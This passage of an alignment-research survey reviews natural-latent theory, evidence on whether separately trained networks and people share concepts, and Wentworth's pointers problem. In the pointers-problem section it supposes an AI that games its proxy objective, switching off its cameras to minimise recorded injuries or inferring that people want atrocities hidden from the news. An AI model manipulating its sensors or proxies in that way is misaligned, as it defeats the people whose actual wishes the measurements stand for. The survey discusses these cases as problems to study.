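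Kirchner made a first attempt to calculate scores for language models. The observables were the tokens at each position in a short text, and the candidate latents were features of a model's internal activity. Kirchner compared three ways of extracting these features: a sparse autoencoder, which learns a large set of features of which only a few are active at a time; principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the activity varies most; and random directions, as a control. Each feature's scope was the set of positions it correlated with.

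On artificial data with seven planted yes-or-no concepts, the sparse autoencoder achieved 86% of the possible improvement over treating each token separately. It also scored best on the openings of children's stories, where its top feature responded to "once upon a time there was a". Principal component analysis scored best on a task in which GPT-2 had to recall which of 50 words came first in a list. The autoencoder used separate features for "gym", "pen" and other words, and a few such features carry less information about which word came first than a few coarse divisions of all 50 words.

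On random passages from the web, no method beat separate filing by more than about 0.1 bits. Kirchner attributes this to the choice of observables, since the fifth token of one passage has no particular relation to the fifth token of another. Phrases or clauses might work better, but two learners would then have to agree on where each one begins and ends.

These tests show that the score can distinguish better divisions from worse ones, which is a weaker claim than Eisenstat's. Kirchner did not check whether two divisions with good scores contain the same concepts, but proposes testing this by training two sparse autoencoders from different random starting points and comparing their features and scopes.

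## Whether separately trained AI systems converge

The theorems on natural latents and condensation describe which concepts two learners would share if both divided up the world well. Researchers can check whether separately trained networks share these concepts by comparing their internal activity.

### Natural, Platonic and convergent concepts

Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis has two parts. The first is that the physical world allows compact summaries, such as the temperature of a gas, that contain nearly all the information about one region that is relevant to distant regions. The second is that a wide range of learners, including people and AIs, will use these summaries as concepts.

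Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) found in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that as vision and language models grow, their measures of similarity between items increasingly match, even though vision models learn from images and language models from text. They suggested that networks are approaching a shared statistical model of reality, which they compared to Plato's ideal forms.

A more modest version, the convergent abstraction hypothesis, followed in May 2026. It is named after convergent evolution, through which sharks and dolphins separately developed similar bodies because both swim fast. Squid hunt in the same seas but have no backbone, and they look quite different. Similarly, the hypothesis holds that learners share concepts when they have similar data, tasks and limits, and that a change in any of these could make their concepts differ. The natural abstraction hypothesis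 attributes shared concepts mostly to the world itself, so different kinds of learners should still form a concept like temperature. Both hypotheses predict that today's networks will resemble one another, so finding a resemblance does not show which hypothesis is right.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to warn that advanced AI could cause human extinction, expects much less agreement. Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, quotes his description of an AI's thinking as "utterly alien on a staggering scale" and gives this view a probability of about 10–20%. If Yudkowsky is right, Wentworth expects a faithful translation of a human concept into the AI's terms to be very long, so people would need great precision to convey it. The theorem on natural latents does not rule this out.

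In his reply to Wentworth, Yudkowsky says he would not be surprised if an AI had a distinct concept of electrons, because electrons help to predict the outside world. He expects larger differences in concepts about possible actions, and the largest in reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on how the learner itself works. "Easy to understand" is reflective, unlike "apple" or "gluon", and an AI may have nothing that corresponds to effort. Yudkowsky considers human values heavily reflective. One reader objected that an AI could learn what people find easy by studying people, without reflecting on itself. The main experiments on convergence do not settle this dispute, because they use photographs, captions and reasoning problems, which mostly involve concepts of the outside world.

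### Two ways to measure similarity

A network turns each item, such as a photograph or a sentence, into a list of numbers called a vector. The numbers in two networks' vectors have no common meaning, so researchers compare how the networks arrange the same items.

One measure, neighbour overlap, finds each item's k nearest neighbours in each network and averages the share that the two sets have in common. Another, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the whole arrangement of items by calculating how similar each pair is in each network, then scoring how well the two sets of similarities match, from 0 to 1. Rotating an arrangement or enlarging it uniformly does not change the CKA score.

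The two measures can disagree completely. Suppose three networks each place eight items on a line: a cat, a lion, a trout, a shark, a car, a bus, a canoe and a ferry. Each item's position is the sum of its points for three properties.

| Network | Points for being a vehicle | Points for living or travelling in water | Points for being large |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 3 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 20 | 1 |
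| C | 20 | 1 | 3 |

A canoe is a small vehicle that travels on water, so its position is 23 in networks A and B and 21 in network C. When each vector is a single number, the CKA between two networks equals the squared correlation between their positions.

| Comparison | Overlap of the nearest neighbour | Overlap of the three nearest | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 100% | 33% | 0.09 |
| A and C | 0% | 100% | 0.98 |
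| Average if we shuffle one network's items | 14% | 43% | 0.14 |

Networks A and B both put the cat next to the lion and the canoe next to the ferry, but A's wide gap separates animals from vehicles, while B's separates land from water. Networks A and C have the same wide gap, but every item has a different nearest neighbour in each. Neighbour overlap is higher for A and B than for A and C when we count one neighbour, but lower when we count three, so the result also depends on the size of the neighbourhood.

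### Similarity and translation

All three networks encode the same three properties. Anyone who knows the points can work out an item's position in one network from its position in another, including for new items. The networks' latents are therefore perfectly translatable, even though the CKA between A and B is below chance.

High similarity doesn't guarantee that one network's vectors can be translated into another's either. A fourth network that recorded only whether something is a vehicle would have a CKA of 0.98 with network A, but nobody could recover an item's size or habitat from it. CKA mostly reflects the properties that vary most in a network's vectors, and a concept that matters to people may account for very little of that variation.

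A more direct test is to look for a formula that turns one network's vectors into the other's. But according to *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026), such a formula can be almost trivial to find with a finite sample. If 1,024 items have vectors of 4,096 numbers, some linear formula will almost always fit perfectly, even between unrelated networks. Researchers can guard against this by testing the formula on items they did not use to find it. The paper also notes that two networks can match on one set of inputs and differ on another, so any claim of convergence applies only to the inputs researchers compared.

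Even a successful translation leaves open what the shared latent represents. In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) apply an argument by the philosopher Jerry Fodor. If an internal state occurs when a system sees a dog, but also when it sees a horse in poor light, the state could represent only dogs, or both dogs and badly lit horses. Even if two networks shared this state exactly, a similarity score would not show which reading is right. Landau and Keren think the answer depends on how the rest of the network uses the state, and similarity measures ignore that use.

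### Correcting for chance

Unrelated networks can also look alike by chance, and some measures make this more likely for larger networks. We can estimate the chance level by shuffling the captions in a set of captioned images and averaging the score over many shuffles. For neighbour overlap among n items, the average is k/(n − 1), or about 1% for ten neighbours among 1,024 images. For CKA, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give it as

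√(d_A × d_B) / (n − 1),

where d_A and d_B are the networks' effective dimensions, roughly the number of directions in which their vectors vary. With 1,024 images, the chance level is 0.03 if both networks have 30 effective dimensions, but 0.29 if both have 300.

Depth can also make networks look more similar than they are. Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks give 144 chances for a coincidental match, while two 40-layer networks give 1,600.

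Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, corrected for both problems. They shuffled the pairings repeatedly, found the best match between layers after each shuffle, and set a threshold that chance would exceed at most 5% of the time. They then rescaled the scores so that the threshold becomes 0 and a perfect match remains 1. If the threshold is 0.4, a raw score of 0.5 becomes (0.5 − 0.4)/(1 − 0.4), or about 0.17.

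Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model, using the same 1,024 captioned Wikipedia images as Huh and colleagues. The correction lowered the correlation between CKA and the language models' ranking by ability from 0.86 to 0.45, and CKA no longer rose systematically with model size. The correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They therefore proposed the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, under which networks converge on which items are near each other but not on the distances between them.

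Shi and colleagues replied in October 2026 that the correction can remove the trend in CKA. The correction's threshold depends on the layers with the highest chance level, which may not be the ones that match best. If that chance level rises faster with model size than the best match does, the corrected score can fall while the raw score rises. The table shows the rank correlation between CKA and model size in four families of language models, averaged over 17 vision models.

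| Language models | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

Pythia's trend remained because its raw scores grew faster than the threshold. When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers, either halfway through the networks or at the end, the direction of the trend in corrected CKA stayed the same in all four families. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

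Shi and colleagues' own results are also fragile. They tested only three sizes of LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA, too few to show a statistically significant trend. The results also depend on how the vectors are prepared. Huh and colleagues' method limits extreme values before scaling every vector to the same length. When Shi and colleagues skipped the first step for BLOOMZ and compared layers halfway through the models, the trend in CKA went from 0.70 to −1.00 and the trend in neighbour overlap from 0.84 to −0.92. Growing agreement about neighbours has held up in more tests than growing agreement about whole arrangements, but this reversal is a reason for caution about both.

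### Coarse and fine agreement

In a collection of 1,024 images, the ten nearest neighbours are the closest 1%, which is not very close. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) enlarged the collection to 15 million captioned images, and the overlap between a vision model's neighbours and a language model's fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the enlarged collections. With more images available, a vision model might match a photograph of a car with another car in the same pose, while a language model matches its caption with one about the same make of car. The overlap stayed stable when the neighbourhood grew with the collection to always include the nearest 1%.

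Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the fall to this change of scale. In their own test, with up to 16,384 images, each doubling of the collection reduced the typical overlap between a vision model and a language model by about a third. The reduction was about 14% for two vision models and under 1% for two language models that differed only in their random starting points. Networks whose training had more in common agreed on finer distinctions.

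Koepke and colleagues tested whether vision and language models disagree because captions leave out visual details. They used descriptions of up to 500 words, and agreement stopped improving after 100 to 250 words. When they compared the order of all the distances between images, a vision model and a language model agreed only 51–58% as well as two vision models did. They also found that, among recent language models, higher scores on reasoning tests no longer go with a better match to vision models.

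Some researchers hoped that networks would agree on more than local neighbourhoods. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) joined all the items in each network with the shortest possible set of links. More capable models shared more of these links but agreed much less on their lengths. But Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the shared links join an item to its nearest neighbour, so counting shared links mostly measures neighbour overlap again.

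Vision and language models differ in which things they represent as closer together. Shi and colleagues tested whether the models instead rank all the distances in the same order and only stretch some more than others. Allowing any stretching that keeps the order typically explained only about 0.1% more of the mismatch than a straight-line rescaling did.

### Shared data and shared design

Even the coarse agreement may depend heavily on human choices about data. Today's networks learn from photographs, text and code that people made, mostly about things on a human scale. Satellite images and medical scans add variety, but people still designed the instruments and decided what to record. A vision model and a language model could therefore agree because both learned from what people chose to photograph and describe.

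*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) gives some evidence that shared text matters. Three of the four language models it covers reliably grouped words on related topics, but only one reliably grouped synonyms, as we would expect if the models' similarity came largely from which words appear together. Model design also seemed to matter. The three models of one design resembled one another more on CKA than any of them resembled the fourth, although neighbour overlap showed no such difference.

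A control experiment suggests that design alone can produce high scores. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared 14 language models from eight families on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions.

| Models | CKA | Neighbour overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, with random weights | 0.864 | 0.592 |
| Trained | 0.612 | 0.435 |

Usama and Chang conclude that networks start out similar and training makes them less so, the opposite of what the Platonic hypothesis implies. But an untrained network still responds to the words in a problem and their order, so two untrained networks could arrange the problems similarly without capturing their meaning. Training might replace this superficial similarity with a smaller amount that reflects meaning. The result makes a CKA of 0.6 between trained models poor evidence for shared concepts,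 but doesn't rule them out.

Usama and Chang also divided each model's layers at the point where a probe could first predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. Average CKA was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it, so the models seem to take in a question similarly and then process it differently. The models were more alike on problems that most of them got wrong (0.897) than on problems that most got right (0.830), though mathematics showed the reverse.

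### Agreement on single features

In the example of the three networks, the hidden properties matched exactly but the overall arrangements differed. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, think real networks resemble this example. In their model, each object has a few attributes, and every network records the same attributes but gives them different weights and adds some noise. Strong networks then match in which objects share many attributes, and therefore in which objects are close neighbours, but not in overall geometry.

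One test used sparse autoencoders to split each network's activity into features. Vision and language models often matched better when items were described by these features than by the original vectors. Language models and models built to represent text also agreed more about common words than rare ones, and the pattern fits an error that shrinks with the square root of a word's frequency. If error does shrink this way, networks will share rare concepts less well than common ones.

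Matching individual features is harder. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the activity of a single network, with the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They paired each feature in one autoencoder with a feature in the other, maximizing the pairs' overall similarity, and counted a pair as shared if its similarity passed a fixed threshold. The autoencoders shared only 42% of their features for Pythia 160M, a small language model, and 30% for the larger Llama 3 8B, where each autoencoder had about 131,000 features. When they trained nine autoencoders on Pythia, about 35% of the features in each appeared in none of the others.

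Many of the unshared features were meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its closest counterpart in another autoencoder responded to fragments inside longer words. Larger autoencoders agreed less, while longer training and an older design increased agreement. Both autoencoders in each comparison were applied to the same network, so their disagreement must come from the method. Two different networks may therefore have the same concepts even if their features don't match.

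In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2, each with about 16,000 features. On average, a feature from one autoencoder had a close match in about 75% of the others, by a slightly looser standard than Paulo and Belrose's. Most features were either stable, recurring in nearly every autoencoder, or unstable, recurring in almost none. Stable features tended to respond to phrases, grammatical roles and broader meanings, while unstable ones tended to respond to punctuation and fragments of words. Removing stable features harmed GPT-2's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones.

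Different runs placed the unstable features in nearly the same region of the network's vector space but in different directions within it, so these features were not just noise. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data, where autoencoders recovered the region containing the planted features but not the features themselves. Ada's and Ben's rotated accounts of pupils' marks had the same ambiguity. Someone looking for a single feature that corresponds to a concept may therefore find none, even if a few features together determine the concept.

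## How closely AI concepts match human ones

Two networks can have similar concepts that differ from people's, so researchers also compare AI systems with people directly. Perfect agreement is an unrealistic standard, because concepts also vary somewhat from person to person.

### Variation among people

Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, asked 1,799 people in the United States to compare either animals or politicians. Each person answered 36 questions about a single animal or politician, such as whether a finch is more similar to a whale or a penguin. They answered every question twice and gave the same answer 88% of the time, so their judgements were fairly stable.

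The researchers then sorted the people who had judged the same word into groups with similar answers. Their statistical method is biased toward fewer groups, but it adds one when answers differ by more than people's own inconsistency would explain. With about 90 people per word, they found 5 to 13 groups for each animal and 9 to 19 for each politician.

A larger sample would probably contain more groups. Marti and colleagues estimated the total with a formula that ecologists use to account for species they have missed. Suppose 90 people fall into ten groups, including four with one member and two with two members. The basic formula adds about 4²/(2 × 2) = 4 unseen groups, for a total of 14. Marti and colleagues conclude that even common nouns have at least ten to thirty variants.

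The variants matter because people often have different ones. The researchers estimate that two people chosen at random have a 14–70% chance of sharing a variant for the animals and a 13–33% chance for the politicians. In a second experiment, 1,000 people answered yes-or-no questions such as "Is a finch smart?", and the method found similar numbers of groups. Most people agreed that seals are slippery, but they disagreed about whether seals are graceful.

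People were largely unaware of this variation. When the researchers asked them how many out of 100 people would give the same answer, they typically guessed about two-thirds, whether the true share was close to zero or as high as 80%.

Marti and colleagues report an average reliability of 50% between people, but this can't be a simple rate of agreement. With only two possible answers, random pairs from a large group must agree about half the time or more on average, yet the figure was as low as 33% for some words. The researchers nonetheless take the 50% average to mean that two random people are as likely to disagree as to agree.

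People with the same latents can also give different answers. Suppose Ada says that a penguin is more like a chicken than a whale, because penguins and chickens are birds, while Ben says it is more like a whale, because penguins and whales swim. Each knows which animals are birds and which ones swim, so they have the same latents but weight them differently, like networks A and B in the previous section. The groups therefore reveal differences in similarity judgements, and people could easily translate some of these. But comparisons among ten familiar animals may miss deeper differences. Marti and colleagues suggest that stranger questions, such as whether a train is more similar to a dolphin or a slime mould, might reveal more variation.

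### Divergence and misalignment

*Dimensions of Disagreement* (Oktar, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two ways people can disagree. Divergence is the distance between their judgements of the same thing, such as the probabilities they give to a claim. Misalignment is a difference in how they represent that thing, and is close to a lack of translatability between their representations. (AI researchers more often use "misalignment" for an AI whose goals differ from the ones people intended.) Researchers usually measure misalignment between people only roughly, by asking both people how similar various things are and comparing their answers.

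Galileo and Pope Urban VIII disagreed about whether the sun is at the centre of the universe. Yet the early sun-centred and earth-centred models predicted nearly the same positions for the planets in the sky. Someone who asked the two men only for the date of the next eclipse would have concluded that they agreed. Astronomers needed particular observations, such as the phases of Venus, to tell the models apart.

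A measurement of alignment covers only the parts of a representation that the researchers thought to ask about, so it can miss other differences. Suppose two people both believe that scientific research produced a vaccine, but only one of them trusts scientists. They would appear perfectly aligned in a survey about where vaccines come from, but they may disagree about whether the vaccine should be compulsory.

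### Choosing the odd one out

Many comparisons between people and AI systems draw on a collection of 4.7 million choices by 12,340 people. For each choice, a person saw pictures of three objects, from a set of 1,854, and picked the odd one out. A random guess would match a person's choice a third of the time. People vary so much that even a perfect model of the average person would match only about two-thirds of individual choices.

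Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, asked two AI models the same questions. GPT-3.5 received written descriptions of the objects, while Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 received the pictures. The researchers used 66 dimensions for the people and 66 for each model, such as "animal-related" or "food-related", to account for most of the predictable choices. Thirty-one of GPT-3.5's dimensions and 42 of Gemini's correlated above 0.4 with a human dimension. This threshold is generous, since at a correlation of 0.4 one dimension accounts for only 16% of the variation in the other.

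Some dimensions matched only in combination. The human dimension for fluids corresponded to two of Gemini's, one for containers and one for fluids. Gemini's dimension for insects overlapped with two human ones, one for animals and one for disgusting things. The theory of condensation allows for such matches, in which a few of one learner's latents together determine one of the other's.

Other differences concerned the senses. People had dimensions for red and for black, but neither model did, even though Gemini saw the pictures. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4's ratings of how similar colours are, and how similar consonants are, reproduce the pattern in human ratings, although it had never seen a colour or heard a consonant. A model can evidently learn from text how red relates to orange and still give colour little weight when it compares a strawberry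 with a fire engine.

Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) point out in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations* that people also acquire some concepts from language alone. They discuss a study by Xu and colleagues that uses language models to separate the contribution of language to human concepts from that of the senses and movement. A model that sees images can still judge them differently from people. In *Human and machine perception of material similarities*, a conference abstract about images of materials, GPT-4o made the same choice as people in 47% of triplets, compared with 33% for guessing.

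The result can also depend on whether researchers question a model or examine its internal activity. Du and colleagues tried both methods on 48 objects. For Qwen2-VL, a model that accepts images, the similarities between objects implied by its answers correlated with the human ones at 0.70, but those calculated from its internal vectors correlated at only 0.42. The vectors came from the part of the model that processes images, so they may leave out knowledge the model used to answer. For the text-only Llama 3.1, the two figures were 0.51 and 0.49.

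A model's answers on one task may be inconsistent with its answers on another. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) compared GPT-3's judgements of which of two things is more like a third with similarities derived from lists of features. The judgements accounted for 82% of the variation in similarities when people wrote the lists, but less than half when GPT-3 did. GPT-3 is now very old, but the test is still a good one, because a model that has a concept of a dog should use it both to list a dog's features and to judge whether a dog is more like a wolf or a cat.

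### What brings language models closer to people

In *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) tested 77 open models on 128 objects, including a lion, a banjo and a car. They asked each model 35,000 questions about which of two objects is more similar to a third, and used the answers to place the objects in a 30-dimensional space. They then rotated, shifted and scaled each model's space to fit one based on people's choices, and calculated how much of the variation in the human space it explained.

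The best predictor of a close match was instruction tuning, further training that teaches a model to follow instructions. Larger models and those trained on more text also matched people better, but neither advantage was statistically significant after controlling for other differences between the models. Training on images did not improve the match.

In a few model families with versions available from different stages of training, training on example answers and on preferences between answers seemed to bring models closer to people, while training on problems with checkable solutions had less effect. This suggests that human judgements produce some of the match. But instruction tuning could also raise the score by making models better at the test, since a model that often misunderstands the question will give erratic answers, which lower its score whatever concepts it has. Consistent with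 this explanation, the match with people had a correlation of 0.68 with scores on a separate test of following instructions.

More capable models don't always match human concepts more closely. GPT-5.4 matched people less well than some open models that scored much lower on a reasoning benchmark. FastText, a much simpler method that gives each word a single fixed vector, matched people well. Much of the similarity between everyday objects must therefore be easy to extract from the statistics of human writing.

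The match was closer for concrete objects and typical members of a category, and weaker for words with several meanings. The human space combines the choices of thousands of people, so it is unclear whether the models did worse on these harder cases or whether people disagree about them more. The psychologists Ledyard Tucker and Samuel Messick warned in 1963 that the average person in such data may not resemble any real person.

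### Categories and their typical members

Unusual members of a category are a harder test of a concept than typical ones. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) used three psychology experiments from the 1970s in which people rated how well 1,049 items fitted 34 categories, such as a robin as a typical bird and a bat as an unusual one.

The researchers first grouped the items by their internal vectors in more than 40 language models. They compared these groups with the human categories using a score that is 0 for the overlap expected by chance and 1 for identical groups. The models typically scored about 0.55 at their best layer. BERT-large, which has only 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, at least as high as models a hundred times larger. Older, simple word vectors did about as well as recent models, so broad categories also seem easy to learn from human text.

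Shani and colleagues then tested whether the vectors for typical items were closer to the vector for their category's name than those for atypical items. The correlation between this closeness and people's typicality ratings was below 0.2 for most models and 0.38 for BERT. The models' vectors therefore reflect which things people call birds much better than which birds people consider good examples. But the distance between two word vectors is a crude measure of typicality. The models might do better if asked directly how typical a penguin is, just as Qwen2-VL's answers about similarity matched people better than its vectors did. Shani and colleagues also could not test closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude, whose vectors are not public.

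Finally, they asked how efficiently people and models sort the items, using the score

I(X; C) + average squared distance from each item to the centre of its group.

The first term is the number of bits of information that an item's group, C, gives about its identity, X. Sorting eight items into two equal groups gives one bit, while putting each in its own group gives three. Larger groups lower the first term but usually raise the second, and a lower total is better.

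The models' groups scored better than the human categories for every number of groups the researchers tried. Shani and colleagues conclude that language models favour compact summaries, while people keep details that help them reason flexibly. If so, we should be less confident that efficient learners will converge on human concepts. However, the comparison appears biased towards the models, because the clustering program chose groups that minimise the distances between a model's vectors within each group, and the human categories then received worse scores when the same vectors were far apart within a category.

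### Training on human judgements

Developers can also train a network directly to match people's similarity judgements. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) did this with vision models in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*. Vision models tend to represent close relationships better than distant ones. For example, one model placed lizards near plants and fruit with similar colours, textures or backgrounds.

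The researchers found a linear transformation of a large vision model's vectors that fitted people's odd-one-out choices, including how uncertain people were. They then used the adjusted model to estimate the similarities within many new triplets of photographs, and trained other vision models to reproduce those estimates.

To test the result, they collected new choices from 473 people on three kinds of triplet. The table shows how often the models picked the same image as most people. The last column shows how often one person's choice matched the majority of the others.

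| What the triplet tests | Models before training | Models after training | One person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differences between broad categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Differences within a category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Category boundaries | 70–94% | Up to 93% | 89% |

The trained models could beat individual people on broad differences because they had learned to predict the majority, and individuals often disagree with the majority. They also became uncertain about many of the triplets that people took a long time to judge. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did not receive this training, did about as well as, or slightly better than, the better vision models did before training.

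The training also helped the models recognise a category from kinds of examples they had not seen when learning it. Their accuracy on a set of photographs that often fool AI systems rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. The models had evidently learned something more general than the answers to particular questions, although these tests measured whether they gave the right label, not whether they judged similarity as people do.

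A match produced by training on human judgements can still be misleading. In an earlier draft of *Dimensions of Disagreement*, Oktar, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) noted that training language models on human feedback rewards answers that people agree with. This reduces divergence between the models' answers and people's, but could leave a model with representations very different from human ones and remove the disagreements that would have revealed the difference. Testing models on new kinds of cases, as Muttenthaler and colleagues did, partly guards against this.

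### Chess concepts with and without human counterparts

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, still found many strong correspondences between human chess concepts and the network's internal representations. None of these concepts were present in the network before training.

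Human data are therefore not always necessary for a match. But AlphaZero and human players had the same rules and goal, so the result fits the convergent abstraction hypothesis, which predicts that learners with similar tasks will share concepts. Chess is also an unusually favourable case because both players can see the whole board. People usually have much less complete evidence about another person's mood, or about whether an action caused harm.

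AlphaZero also had concepts that people lacked. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched its internal representations for concepts that were new to people but teachable, without deciding in advance what they would be. They taught the concepts to four grandmasters and measured what the players learned. The grandmasters were able to learn from AlphaZero's concepts, so people can acquire at least some concepts that an AI has and they lack.

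The researchers' success in teaching some concepts doesn't show what share of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn, because they deliberately looked for teachable ones and their students were among the best chess players in the world. A grandmaster who learns to find AlphaZero's moves may be using a different concept that leads to the same moves in the positions tested.

Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, suggest that language models may use some distinctions that no human concept can adequately express. Part of their case is a counting argument, like Wentworth and Lorell's about the possible meanings of a child's word. We could in principle list all finite descriptions, but an idealised network's internal states have too many possible properties to list, so most of those properties have no finite description. The same is true of an idealised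 brain or weather system, though, and the argument doesn't show that any trained network uses a property with no such description.

Pierucci and colleagues accept that this is an open empirical question. They propose looking for internal states that researchers can reliably identify and that change a model's behaviour when altered, even if nobody can say what the states represent. More persuasively, they point out that researchers train probes on examples that people have labelled, so they mostly find concepts they already have. Similarity experiments have the same limitation. They use familiar objects such as lions and banjos, so they can't reveal how many of a model's concepts have no human counterpart.

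## Whether the concepts behind human values meet the conditions

Lions and banjos are easy cases because people can see them, but much of what people value is something they can't see. For example, someone may hope that a friend who disappeared ten years ago is living happily, and never find out.

### The pointers problem

In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth imagines an AI that tries to learn what someone wants by showing them pictures of possible worlds and asking them to rank the worlds. In one world a genocide is happening in a remote country, but none of the pictures show it. The person ranks this world about as highly as a similar one without the genocide, though they would much prefer the one without it. If pictures from other worlds show mass graves, probably in news broadcasts, the person will rank those worlds low. The AI may then conclude that people want mass killings kept out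 of the news.

The AI has learned about the person's estimates of the world, but the person cares about the world itself. For example, people want strangers to be happy, not just to smile in photographs. In Wentworth's terms, human values are a function of latent variables in people's own models of the world. The pointers problem is to work out what those variables correspond to, if anything, in the world or in an AI's model.

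Watching what people do doesn't solve this problem. Suppose Ada's utility is her neighbour's happiness plus the happiness of a stranger abroad, whom she cannot affect. When she compares two actions, the stranger's happiness adds the same amount to both and cancels out. She therefore makes the same choices as someone who cares only about the neighbour, and no one could tell the difference from any record of her behaviour.

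The AI could instead describe its possible actions and ask people to rank them. But people can't foresee all the consequences, and their models of the world may not include some of the actions, just as a medieval farmer's didn't include genetic engineering.

Programmers could also define the AI's goal in terms of its own sensor readings, which remain available however much its model of the world changes. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, found this approach unsatisfactory because the readings are only a proxy for what people want and the AI may try to manipulate them. For example, an AI designed to minimise the injuries its cameras record could switch the cameras off.

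An AI that uses a person's model inherits its mistakes, but an AI with a better model may have no variable that matches what the person cares about. This dilemma would be much less serious if every good model contained the same variables.

### The argument from convergence

The hope that it does can be set out in three steps:

1. What people value depends on latents in their models of the world.
2. Any capable learner in our environment must have those latents too.
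3. A capable AI therefore has them.

Wentworth gave a full version of this argument in *Alignment By Default* (2020), which distinguishes having a latent for something from only containing information about it. A simulation of every molecule in a forest or a crowd would contain all the information about the trees or the people's values without representing either as a distinct thing. Wentworth expects real learners to represent them distinctly because they can't track every molecule and have to summarise. Many neural networks trained only to predict do have a single neuron or direction that responds to trees. Wentworth thinks people have values in roughly the way that trees have branching patterns, and gave a 70% chance that a broad class of predictive systems would represent human values simply.

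One objection to the first step is that latents may not refer to anything. *Cognitive Constructivism and the Epistemic Significance of Sharp Statistical Hypotheses* (2010) quotes the statistician Brian Everitt, who wrote in 1984 that latents will "never be anything more than is contained in the observed variables". On this view, verbal ability is shorthand for the correlations between certain tests. This view may be right about verbal ability, but it is hard to accept about a stranger's happiness, because people who value that happiness care about more than they could observe.

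The first step also covers only the inputs to people's values. Two voters can agree about who is in pain and who has too little money, yet want different laws because they weigh these things differently. Shared latents would let an AI understand the disagreement but wouldn't determine which side it should take. The inputs also vary between people, who often have different variants of the concept behind even a common noun.

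The second step faces more objections. *Abstractions are not Natural* suggests that for any concept, one could build a learner that observes the same world but fails to form the concept, by giving it different senses. A system without colour vision would have no use for "blue". But the natural latent theorem allows learners to have different senses, so it can still apply to concepts that leave many kinds of evidence. A blind person can tell from a friend's voice that the friend is happy, but has no comparable way to find out that a shirt is blue.

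Concepts that match in ordinary cases can also differ in unusual ones. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, the May 2026 post that proposed the hypothesis, gives the example of image classifiers, which mostly label photographs of apples as people do. But a change to the pixels that people barely notice can make a classifier label an apple a toaster with high confidence. When researchers trained classifiers to give consistent answers at several resolutions, the changes that caused errors made sense to people too. For instance, a cloud image altered to be classified as a mountain had a dark outline and used the cloud's white as snow. The networks could learn human-like concepts from photographs, but only with the right design.

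There may also be many natural ways to summarise human values, and an AI might settle on the wrong one. *contra steiner on too many natural abstractions* replies that naturalness comes in degrees, and that AI systems will tend to use the most natural summary. But the post also guesses that this summary would not be quite the set of values people would want a powerful AI to pursue.

An AI with far more capacity than a brain may need fewer of the summaries that people use, though Wentworth thinks real systems will need them for the foreseeable future.

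### A tree, pain, consent and fairness

The second step may hold for some concepts and fail for others, so it helps to test them one at a time. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) criticises work on natural latents for repeatedly using gases, dogs and biased coins as examples, and very rarely considering anything like friendship or goodness. Its own examples range from balls to monogamy and consciousness, but it leaves the mathematics for later. We therefore reached the verdicts below on pain, consent and fairness ourselves, by applying the definitions from earlier sections. Wentworth supports the favourable verdict on trees, arguing that even an alien could notice that examining one tree gives information about others, but the details are again ours.

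| Concept | Exchangeable cases | Identifiability | Redundancy | Agreed predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | Yes, within a species | Mostly | Yes, across large parts | Yes |
| Pain | Roughly, for similar patients | Partly | Only for visible pain | Mostly, for humans |
| Consent | Only within one kind of agreement | Only with data on pressure and understanding | Only if people's reactions track it | On behaviour, but not on validity |
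| Fairness | Disputed | For each standard, but not for their weights | For each standard, but not for the verdict | On what people will say, but not on who is right |

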